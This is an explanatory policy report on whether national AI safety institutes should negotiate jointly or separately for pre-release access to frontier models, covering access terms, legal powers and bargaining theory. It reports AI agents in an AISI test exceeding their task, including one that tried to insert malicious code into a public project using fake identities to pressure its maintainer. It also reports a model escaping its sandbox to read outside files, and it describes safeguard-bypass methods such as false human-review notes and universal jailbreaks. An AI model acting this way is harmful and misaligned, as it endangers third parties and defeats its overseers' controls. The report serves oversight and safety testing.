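# Should national AI safety institutes negotiate together or separately for access to unreleased AI models?

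## National AI safety institutes and access to unreleased models

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, mainly to find out whether they could help someone do serious harm and how well their safeguards work. Britain opened the first one in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with over 100 technical staff and "priority access to top models".

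Its American counterpart has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), under a plan announced in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Most of its published agreements and test results predate the latest change, so CAISI remains the more convenient name.

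A typical test gives a model a dangerous task in a safe setting and measures how far it gets. In one test that AISI and CAISI both use, evaluators give the model initial access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines, then count how many of the 32 steps of an attack it completes on its own. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete all 32 steps, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI's remit also includes biological and chemical weapons. Evaluators also try to get past the safeguards that should make a model refuse dangerous requests.

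### Testing before release and testing afterwards

Once a model is released, an institute can test roughly what the public can use. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and an institute can then run the model on its own computers without asking permission. CAISI has assessed several Chinese models of this kind, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, according to NIST's list of the centre's releases. If a developer keeps the weights private, an institute can still use the model as a customer would, but with the public safeguards switched on. Measuring the most the model can do usually still requires the developer's help.

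Testing before release (pre-deployment access) gives developers time to fix flaws. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were gone by release. This is good evidence that outside testers find serious flaws and that a developer will act on them. It is weaker evidence that the flaws would have remained without outside testing, since OpenAI's own staff might have caught some of them.

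When institutes test a model only after its release, there can be little time to act on what they find. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, four days before that deadline, AISI and CAISI published preliminary findings that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. A developer can patch every copy of a model only while it runs solely on the developer's own servers, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

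Institutes with early access to a model can also get deeper access. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

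### Why the developer usually decides

An unreleased model is stored on computers that the developer owns or rents. An institute cannot buy or download it, so without a legal right to access, it has to ask. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill. The paper still considers the institute highly effective and credits its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Voluntary access can work well as long as companies remain willing to cooperate.

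The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all of which include commitments to work with AISI. Such memoranda normally record intentions and create no legally enforceable rights. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing in September 2026. The company's general commitment to cooperate evidently left it free to refuse a particular test.

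A foreign institute may need both the developer's agreement and the tolerance of the developer's home government. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that later that month the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, because these are American companies.

### What the Network can and cannot do

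An institute that can only request access has an obvious reason to join with others, and a group of institutes already exists. Ten government bodies launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes it as a forum for technical expertise and names four areas of work: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The members plan to work towards common best practices for testing, which "may include" joint testing exercises and sharing results from domestic evaluations, "as appropriate".

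In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government's press release on the change, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The coordinator convenes the members and drafts documents. For 2026, this meant leading the effort to turn the members' shared lessons into best-practice documents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The network had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026.

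None of this gives the Network a mandate to negotiate access for its members. The mission statement, the announcement of the new name, and the Network statements of February and July 2026 contain no such provision, and nothing about a common position towards developers or one member signing an agreement for another. They do not prohibit joint negotiation either. Two or three members could bargain together under their own authority, but they would be starting from scratch, and the coordinator would have no special standing to speak for them.

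A bloc of all ten would also have conflicting purposes. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says CAISI's duties include representing US interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) adds that CAISI will continue to advocate for US interests in the Network. CAISI can still share a good deal of measurement science with the other nine, but it seems less likely to join them in a demand that an American company would rather refuse.

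### Who has legal power

The members would enter any negotiation with very different legal positions. The table compares three of the most important positions with that of Singapore, a smaller member.

| Institute | Basis for access | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Goodwill and memoranda of understanding; no power to compel | AISI has no legal remedy |
| CAISI (US) | Voluntary agreements with developers | CAISI has no power of its own to compel testing |
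| AI Office (EU) | Article 92 of the EU's AI Act | The European Commission can impose fines |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Membership of the Network gives no right of access; any such right would have to come from Singaporean law | The Network has no sanction to offer |

CAISI's position is weaker than one might expect, given that so many leading developers are based in the United States. In late June 2026 it still had no statute of its own, though a House committee had just advanced a bill to put it into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). On 3 August the White House said that it had finalised a framework for evaluating advanced models. The framework is voluntary, and officials did not disclose its text, testing metrics or starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026).

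The centre is also small. Its allocation of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of AISI's budget, and by November 2026 it had no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to findings being altered or muted to suit the industry, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money. A foreign institute that enters a shared arrangement with CAISI could therefore see its partner's priorities change quickly.

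Unlike the other bodies in the table, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, is a regulator. It enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require changes, backed by fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

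On paper, the European Commission has very wide access to models. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for a model's weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to turn off any logging of what the evaluators do.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act is of limited use for testing models before release because it is an investigative power and does not provide for routine tests of each new model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check a developer's compliance when the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to matter across the EU. The office must first consult the European AI Board, on which the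 member states sit.

The other limit is uncertainty about timing, because neither Article 92 nor the regulation's article on access expressly mentions unreleased models. The regulation does allow the Commission to keep a model off the market in urgent cases, on a first finding of an infringement. That power would give the Commission strong leverage before a launch, but it is different from a right to test the model beforehand. Staffing is a further constraint. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation to increase the office's supervisory staff to at least 160 by 2030.

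### Four kinds of cooperation

When people speak of institutes "working together" on testing, they can mean at least four activities, only one of which involves negotiating as a group.

Institutes can agree on shared testing methods without any developer's consent. The Network's first best-practice guide, completed in July 2026, is an example. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers topics including choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, and elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance.

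An institute can use another's test results without testing the models itself. AISI, for instance, has published a comparison of cyber abilities in which two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Results on an unreleased model are harder to share, because the developer may have made confidentiality a condition of access. Some details are also dangerous in themselves. An essay for the Network by Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency but makes an exception for sensitive material such as test data on biological weapons.

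In joint testing, two or more institutes test the same model under a shared plan. The British and American institutes did this with OpenAI's o1 model in a pre-deployment evaluation published in December 2024. They later tested Kimi K3 together, after its release.

Joint bargaining takes place before any testing and concerns whether institutes get access to a model and on what conditions. Institutes bargain jointly when they seek access as one party, or when they agree among themselves what each will insist on. For example, AISI and the Singapore institute would be bargaining jointly if both told a developer that neither would sign for less than three weeks of testing, even if they then ran their tests separately. The closest real case is the European Commission's 2026 negotiation with Anthropic over the company's Mythos model, in which one body negotiated for the EU's 27 countries.

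Institutes can test models jointly without negotiating access jointly. Each can reach its own agreement with a developer and then pool the technical work. These agreements tend to be separate. Microsoft's post *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced separate partnerships with two governments, one through CAISI and the other through AISI. Google DeepMind also has separate agreements with CAISI and AISI. A good record of joint testing therefore shows that institutes can work together once they have access, but it is little evidence of whether they would have gained access sooner, or on better terms, by negotiating as a group.

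The first question is whether joint bargaining adds leverage, so that a developer willing to turn down one institute would give more access to several. The second is whether it makes each institute less independent, and so less free to press its own demands or publish an unwelcome finding when the others, or their governments, would prefer to keep the developer happy.

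## Deciding what access to ask for

An institute needs to know what it wants from a developer before it can judge whether negotiating with partners would help. Access has many separate terms, and a developer can be generous with one while another makes the offer almost worthless. For example, a model with every safeguard removed is of little use to a team that has two days to test it. The terms also affect the developer differently, since a longer testing window may delay a launch while deeper access to the model increases the risk of a leak. An institute that ranks its requests in advance will know which ones it can give up.

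### The access window

The length of the access period limits which tests an institute can run. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the institute's first year, describes three tiers of testing. Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking the results and writing a report. Standard tests add manual work, such as inventing new ways around the safeguards, and take one to two weeks. The deepest tests use teams of outside experts and can take several weeks. A worrying result in one tier should lead to tests in the next, so an institute with only one week of access can discover that it needs deeper tests but have no time to run them.

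*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers given three weeks or less often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

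Actual windows have usually been much shorter. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the published figures, many of them from system cards, the reports that developers issue on a model's abilities and safety. An AI model did the initial research, and the blogger spot-checked and corrected it. The list omits tests of undisclosed length, so it may not be typical of the industry. METR and SecureBio, which appear in the list, are independent testers outside government.

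| Model and release date | Tester | Time with the model | Who set the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | Not stated |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) | Not stated |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week | Anthropic |
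| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Not stated |

The two entries that name a developer are based on the wording of that developer's system card. OpenAI wrote that it gave METR the model for seven days, and Anthropic described its arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". In the other cases, the developer still largely controlled the length of the access window, because it decided when to hand over the model and when to launch it.

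Neither AISI nor CAISI had more than eight days in any of these cases. METR came closest to the European norm, receiving GPT-5 four weeks before its release. The short window for Opus 4.6 led Apollo Research, another independent tester, to decline to give any formal assessment of the model, because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

Opus 4.6 is also the only model on the list that the two government institutes clearly had for different lengths of time. Agreeing on a minimum length of access might have closed the gap. But AISI's three days could also reflect its own staffing or priorities, so the difference is weak evidence that it negotiated less well.

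An institute should also ask to start testing early. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are now emerging earlier, while developers are still building their systems. Testing in the last week before launch is too late to prevent harm from a model the developer's staff are already using, and it leaves little time to fix any problems the testers find.

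### The version of the model and its safeguards

An early start has a drawback, because developers keep changing a model until they release it. Charnock and colleagues warn that after 20 business days the version the testers had may differ too much from the one the public gets. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the final one, but it described how to measure that similarity as an open scientific question. An institute that never sees the final version cannot be sure that its findings apply to it. An institute could sensibly ask for an early version for the long tests and a few days with the final version to repeat the most important ones.

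AISI also asks for both the normal version of each model, which refuses harmful requests, and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. Testers use the helpful-only version to learn what the model can do, and the normal version to learn how well the safeguards stop users from accessing those abilities. With only the normal version, they may be unable to tell whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacks the ability or because it refused. For the same reason, AISI wants to be able to switch the separate safety filters on and off.

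AISI's list also includes fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples the tester chooses. This can bring out harmful abilities that ordinary prompts do not, so it gives a better estimate of the worst a determined user could achieve. The case for it is strongest when the developer plans to publish the weights or sell fine-tuning as a service, because outsiders will then be able to fine-tune the model too.

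Charnock and colleagues sort these and other kinds of access into three levels:

- **Black-box access** lets testers send prompts and read the answers. It can include a helpful-only version and switchable filters. It is enough to find many dangerous abilities, but it has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.
- **Grey-box access** adds fine-tuning and a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Testers can use those probabilities to estimate how often a model would give a dangerous answer without having to sample thousands of answers.
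- **White-box access** opens up all the model's internal calculations. Testers can alter them directly, which sometimes exposes abilities that no prompt had revealed.

The developer's risk rises with each level of access. Someone with the word probabilities can work out parts of a model's design, and someone with white-box access may be able to reconstruct some of its weights. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the model on its own servers and letting testers work through a controlled connection, or by inviting them to its offices. Even so, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outside testers often get only black-box access.

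### Reasoning, internal information and computing budget

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A tester who can read this raw reasoning may see whether a model recognised a dangerous request and held back, or tried to answer and failed. Without the reasoning, both cases can look like the same wrong answer.

Developers also hold much information that no test would reveal. Charnock and colleagues list four types: training data, the settings and tools of the released product, the results of internal tests, and details of the safeguards. Internal test results may be the most useful to an institute with little time. If the developer's own team got a much higher score on a similar task, the institute knows that its methods are failing to draw out the model's full ability. AISI therefore asks for regular technical discussions with the staff who know the model best, before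 and during testing.

A developer can offer a weaker substitute for full reports and transcripts. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That gave METR some reassurance, but no way to find errors in OpenAI's methods, which it could have done with the full documents.

The value of such information depends on how much time testers have. Testers with one week will have little time to read a long account of the training data, so they would do better to ask for a briefing and the model's word probabilities, which let them reach firm results with fewer attempts. Deeper access can therefore make up for part of a short testing period, but it cannot replace every other term of the agreement, because a black-box tester will miss some faults no matter how many documents the developer supplies.

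The computing budget gets less attention, but it can change a result considerably. In the 32-step simulated network attack that AISI uses, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed around 22 steps on average with a budget of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI plots its scores against the number of tokens, so readers can see how far a model got with each number of tokens. An institute with a much smaller budget might have to stop the attack early and so underestimate the model. Limits on how fast testers can send requests have a similar effect because they reduce the number of attempts, and a few attempts may not be enough to separate ability from luck.

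### Security, and what happened at AISI in July 2026

Developers' main requirement is that testing should not leak their secrets or cause harm. AISI gives each team only the access its role requires, and uses code names for each main company and each pre-release test. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing further measures from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of everything a tester opens.

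In August 2026 AISI disclosed an incident that gives developers good reason to ask for more. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a hacking challenge for AI agents 122 times, using seven models. It switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and deliberately gave the agents open internet access, so that they would have the same tools as a human attacker. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

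In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used fake identities it had created to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The behaviour began on 25 July, when nobody was watching the runs as they happened. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut down the tests within about an hour. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

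AISI attributes the behaviour partly to its own choices. Errors in some of the instructions led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution. The legal news service Out-Law noted in its account of the technical report that the agents also had no explicit instructions about what they must not do on the internet. Under these conditions, the incident is weak evidence of how often the models would act this way in ordinary use. It is better evidence of how secure the testing was, which a developer would want to know before handing over its next model.

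The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes: restricting internet access, monitoring tests in real time, and reassessing how it designs the tests and the systems that contain them. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had made these changes by 1 October, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

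A developer could reasonably ask any institute for the same controls, and for proof that they work. At least one other tester has had the same problem as AISI. Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Anthropic withheld the same model from AISI before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The timing alone does not show that AISI's own incident was the reason.

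Stricter security may conflict with the institutes' wish to keep their tests private. AISI asks developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests, because a company that knew the questions could prepare its next model for them. After the events of July, a developer may want to watch the tests live. The institute could instead do the monitoring itself and let an independent reviewer check that it works, or the developer could see only security alerts and not the questions or answers.

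### Confidentiality, publication and sharing

Confidentiality clauses protect the developer's unreleased product, but an institute has to settle what they cover and how long they last. An institute that is never allowed to publish its findings can still warn its own government and help the developer fix faults, but the public and other governments will learn only what the developer chooses to tell them.

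Such accounts can lack detail. Before it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026, Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and other outside groups had spent thousands of hours attacking the models' safeguards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all of them (Quartz, 2026). This is useful, but it does not show how long AISI had for testing or which narrower weaknesses it found. An institute with the right to publish could publish those details.

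AISI's record suggests that it can publish only some of its results. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed evaluations of named models, although AISI had also tested 22 models that it did not name. Readers could learn from the anonymous results that every model was vulnerable to jailbreaks, but not which models to avoid. AISI has since published results for some named models, including a cyber evaluation of GPT-5.5.

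A good compromise would give the developer until a fixed date to check the institute's draft for trade secrets and dangerous details, but no power to change its conclusions. The review would delay publication a little.

The right to share results with other institutes needs its own clause, because permission to publish a summary after release doesn't help a partner that is testing the same model beforehand. Sharing results during testing lets two institutes compare scores and find out why they differ. It also makes them less likely to repeat each other's work or miss a fault that one of them has already found.

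### What follows a bad finding

Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides what to do if an institute finds, three days before launch, that a model gives real help with a biological weapon. NIST says that CAISI's agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that the company makes the final decision. In its early lessons, AISI called for shared risk thresholds and an understanding of what developers should do when a model crosses one. It was also still working out how to tell a developer about findings related to national security.

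An institute without legal powers can still ask for an agreement that gives it extra days of testing whenever light tests produce a worrying result, and that commits the developer to reply in writing before launch. The most useful term would be a right to test the corrected model. By repeating the attack that worked, the institute could learn whether the repair is real or only blocks the exact prompts in its report, without having to rely on the developer's assurance.

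### What existing agreements promise

An institute looking for a precedent will find few of these terms in public. The first US agreements, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, set up a framework for the US institute to receive major new models before and after release, and for joint research on risks and how to reduce them, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes them as not legally binding. The announcement did not specify a window length, model version or computing budget, and the agreements themselves do not appear to be public.

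The US institute later renegotiated its agreements to match new directives from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In May 2026 a spokesperson said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under "updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The updated texts also appear to be unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell which access terms changed.

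The same is true of the agreements that CAISI announced that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They provide for tests before and after release and support testing in classified environments, where experts can use secret intelligence about weapons or hostile groups to design their tests. An institute limited to open information cannot do this. Specialists from across the US government may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear what testing standards CAISI would use.

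Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, which is strong evidence that voluntary agreements can produce deep access. This doesn't prove that CAISI can insist on such access, because NIST was describing developers' practice rather than their commitments.

The two US announcements also differ on foreign partners. In 2024 the US institute planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI its feedback "in close collaboration with" its British counterpart. The 2026 announcement mentions experts from other US agencies but no foreign institute. The unpublished agreements may still allow sharing abroad, but classified work would make that harder, since a partner's staff would need security clearance.

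Britain has published more, though its texts are broad political agreements that cover subjects from public services to data centres. Google DeepMind is to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" under the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), published by AISI's parent department, DSIT. The memorandum runs for 36 months and is not legally binding. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is vaguer. Under it, cooperation "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI and a new programme for sharing technical information. Neither text specifies an access window, a model version or a right to publish. The main commitment on AISI in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* is that AISI and the company will continue their research collaboration.

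The Google DeepMind and OpenAI memoranda both leave room for separate binding agreements, so more detailed testing contracts may exist, but none appears to be public. AISI also announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. It covers shared data and joint publications. AISI's partnership with Microsoft covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The full terms of these two arrangements do not appear to be public either.

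AISI has had more access than the published texts provide for. It reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it in-depth access for work on their safeguards, including tools and details that neither company had made public. The best guide to what a developer will accept is therefore what it has already given to someone else. Two institutes that want to bargain together should first compare their own agreements, if their confidentiality clauses allow it.

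### Two institutes in a ten-day window

The terms matter even more when institutes have to share a period of access. Suppose a developer offers two institutes ten working days to share. While it has access, each institute needs two days to connect its systems and check that its tests run, and two more to write its report.

If both institutes work in parallel for the full ten days, each has six days for testing, or 12 in total. If they take turns, with five days each, each has only one day for testing, or two in total. Both arrangements delay the developer's launch by ten days, but parallel work requires the developer to support two teams at once and supply computing power to both.

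Preparation helps most when time is short. AISI designs its tests and drafts its reports before it receives a model. If each institute in the example saved one day this way, testing time would rise from six days to seven if they worked in parallel, and from one day to two if they worked in turn. AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, less than the four days of set-up and reporting in the example, so an institute with that little time would have to do most of that work in advance.

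The institutes must then decide whether to divide the tests or check each other's work. Suppose there are four areas to test: biology, cyber attacks, safeguards and the model's ability to act on its own. One institute needs three days for each area and has time to cover two. Suppose also that the model has one serious flaw, equally likely to be in any area, and that a single test of the right area finds it 80 percent of the time. Two fully independent tests of that area would find it 96 percent of the time, because both would miss it only 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

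| Plan | Areas covered | Areas tested twice | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide all the tests | 4 | 0 | 80% |
| Share one area and divide the rest | 3 | 1 | 64% |
| Both test the same two areas | 2 | 2 | 48% |

Institutes find the most flaws by dividing the areas to test among themselves. A second test of biology raises the chance of catching a flaw there by 16 percentage points, while leaving another area untested lowers the chance of catching a flaw in that area by 80 points. The second biology test is therefore worth more than a test of the other area only if the expected harm from a flaw in biology is over five times that from a flaw in the other area. That is possible, given how many people a biological weapon could kill.

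The calculation probably overstates the benefit of the second test. Two institutes that use the same methods will tend to miss the same flaws, which lowers the 96 percent figure towards 80. They gain most from checking each other when their methods differ.

Cross-checking also makes results more credible, a benefit the table leaves out. When only one institute has tested an area, nobody can easily tell whether a clean result means a safe model or a poor test, and a developer who dislikes a bad result can blame the tester. The institutes could recover part of this benefit by dividing the areas and then spending a few hours repeating each other's most serious findings. This would expose false alarms, but not flaws that the first team missed. Both agreements would have to let the institutes exchange results while the window is still open.

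## Working out how much bargaining power each side has

A developer will grant a longer testing window or a right to share results only if it expects to gain more from the testing than it loses by agreeing to those terms. To judge how much it can ask for, an institute needs to estimate what the developer would gain and lose from a government test, and what each side could do without a deal.

### What a developer gains from testing, and what it pays

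The most concrete gain for developers is expert findings. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws. CAISI first thought other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them, but when it added an attack that hijacks the agent itself, the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

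Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar help. Government testers got past an early safety filter by adding notes, such as a false claim that a human had already reviewed the material. They also found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw. The two companies published their accounts on the same day, and both had reason to present the cooperation as a success, but the fixes they list are specific enough to be convincing.

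Testing also makes a developer's safety claims more credible, because a government body has tried to prove them wrong. OpenAI lists "accountability and trust" among the benefits of testing. A good relationship with an institute may also earn a company goodwill from ministers who buy and regulate AI systems.

In some countries, testing can affect whether a company may sell its model. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the American arrangements as a de facto licensing system. Earlier in 2026, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan. If a government can stop a launch, a good result from its institute could be worth more to the developer than all other benefits combined. Most institutes can offer nothing comparable. Even in the United States, there are doubts about what companies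 get in return for voluntary testing, according to Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside*.

Testing takes up developers' staff time. OpenAI's and AISI's teams met about once a week from May to August 2025, and OpenAI built custom versions of its systems for the tests. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with its government testers during critical phases. Testing can also delay a launch, which is expensive if a competitor is about to release a similar model.

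The risk of leaks is harder to estimate. Anthropic gave testers its safeguard designs and a record of known vulnerabilities, and OpenAI let AISI read the private reasoning of the models that monitor its users. If this material leaked, attackers could use it to defeat the safeguards. Neither company quantifies any of these burdens, so an institute should ask which ones worry the developer most. A company short of engineers may agree to a long test that needs little support, while a company in a hurry to launch may prefer a short, intensive one.

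### What each side can do without a deal

A party's outside option is what it can still do or get if the negotiation fails. A developer can release its model without an institute testing it first. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.1, the first of its models released without pre-release testing by AISI.

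A developer can also find other testers. Anthropic runs public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and hires specialist teams. OpenAI says its biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, inside and outside the company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. A private tester usually lacks secret intelligence, and its approval may carry less weight with a government. But as these alternatives improve, a developer loses less by turning an institute down.

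An institute's alternatives to pre-release access are mostly worse. It can test the model after release, study open-weight models, read a partner's results, or put its staff on other research. These are useful, but none helps fix a dangerous model before launch.

An institute's threat to refuse to test carries little weight. AISI says the purpose of its safeguards work is to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers make their systems more secure. If it refused a reasonable offer, it would fail at both. The developer knows this and can expect the institute to accept in the end.

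Two narrower threats are more believable. An institute can decline a test that is too short to be worth its staff's time, as Apollo Research did when it gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6. It can also say publicly that it had no access, or too little to reach a conclusion. A public statement takes little effort and denies the developer some of the credibility it wanted. But it would work poorly on a developer that doesn't care about the institute's opinion, and it could damage the relationship. The institute should decide on the minimum terms it will accept before talks begin, because a threat invented after a poor offer will look like a bluff.

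### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for predicting how two parties will divide the benefits of a deal. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement with the highest product of the two parties' gains over their outside options. If the parties can divide the benefits freely and bargain equally well, the result is an equal split of the total gain. For example, if the total gain is 8, a split of 4 and 4 has a product of 16, while a split of 5 and 3 has a product of 15.

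Each party therefore gets its outside option plus half of what the deal adds:

**Institute's share = its outside option + ½ × (total value − both outside options)**

Suppose testing is worth 8 to a developer after it pays for staff and other support, and neither side gets anything without a deal. If they split the gain equally, the institute gets 4. It receives this as concessions, such as extra days or a right to publish, that reduce the developer's gain by 4 in total. If the developer could instead get testing worth 2 from a nonprofit, the deal would add only 6, so the institute would get 3 and the developer 5. Each point the developer adds to its outside option reduces the institute's share by half a point.

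Under the same rule, an institute has less bargaining power if it also wants the test. Suppose the test is worth 8 to the developer and 4 to the institute, which will learn from it. The total is now 12, and each side should get 6. The institute already gets 4 from the test itself, so the developer needs to add only 2 in concessions. If the test were worth 8 to both, the developer would not have to concede anything.

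Equal bargaining skill is an assumption. A party that can wait usually does better. A developer with a fixed launch date may therefore give up more than half, and an institute whose minister has promised results by a summit may do the same.

### Two institutes and one developer

*Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) models the choice between joint and separate bargaining for two groups of workers who must reach agreements with the same firm. The groups organise jointly if they are substitutes, meaning either can do much of the other's work. They stay separate if they are complements, meaning each is worth more to the firm when the other is there too.

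The result is easy to reproduce for two institutes. Suppose testing by both is worth 8 to the developer, and the developer gets nothing if neither tests. Each institute also gets nothing if it makes no deal.

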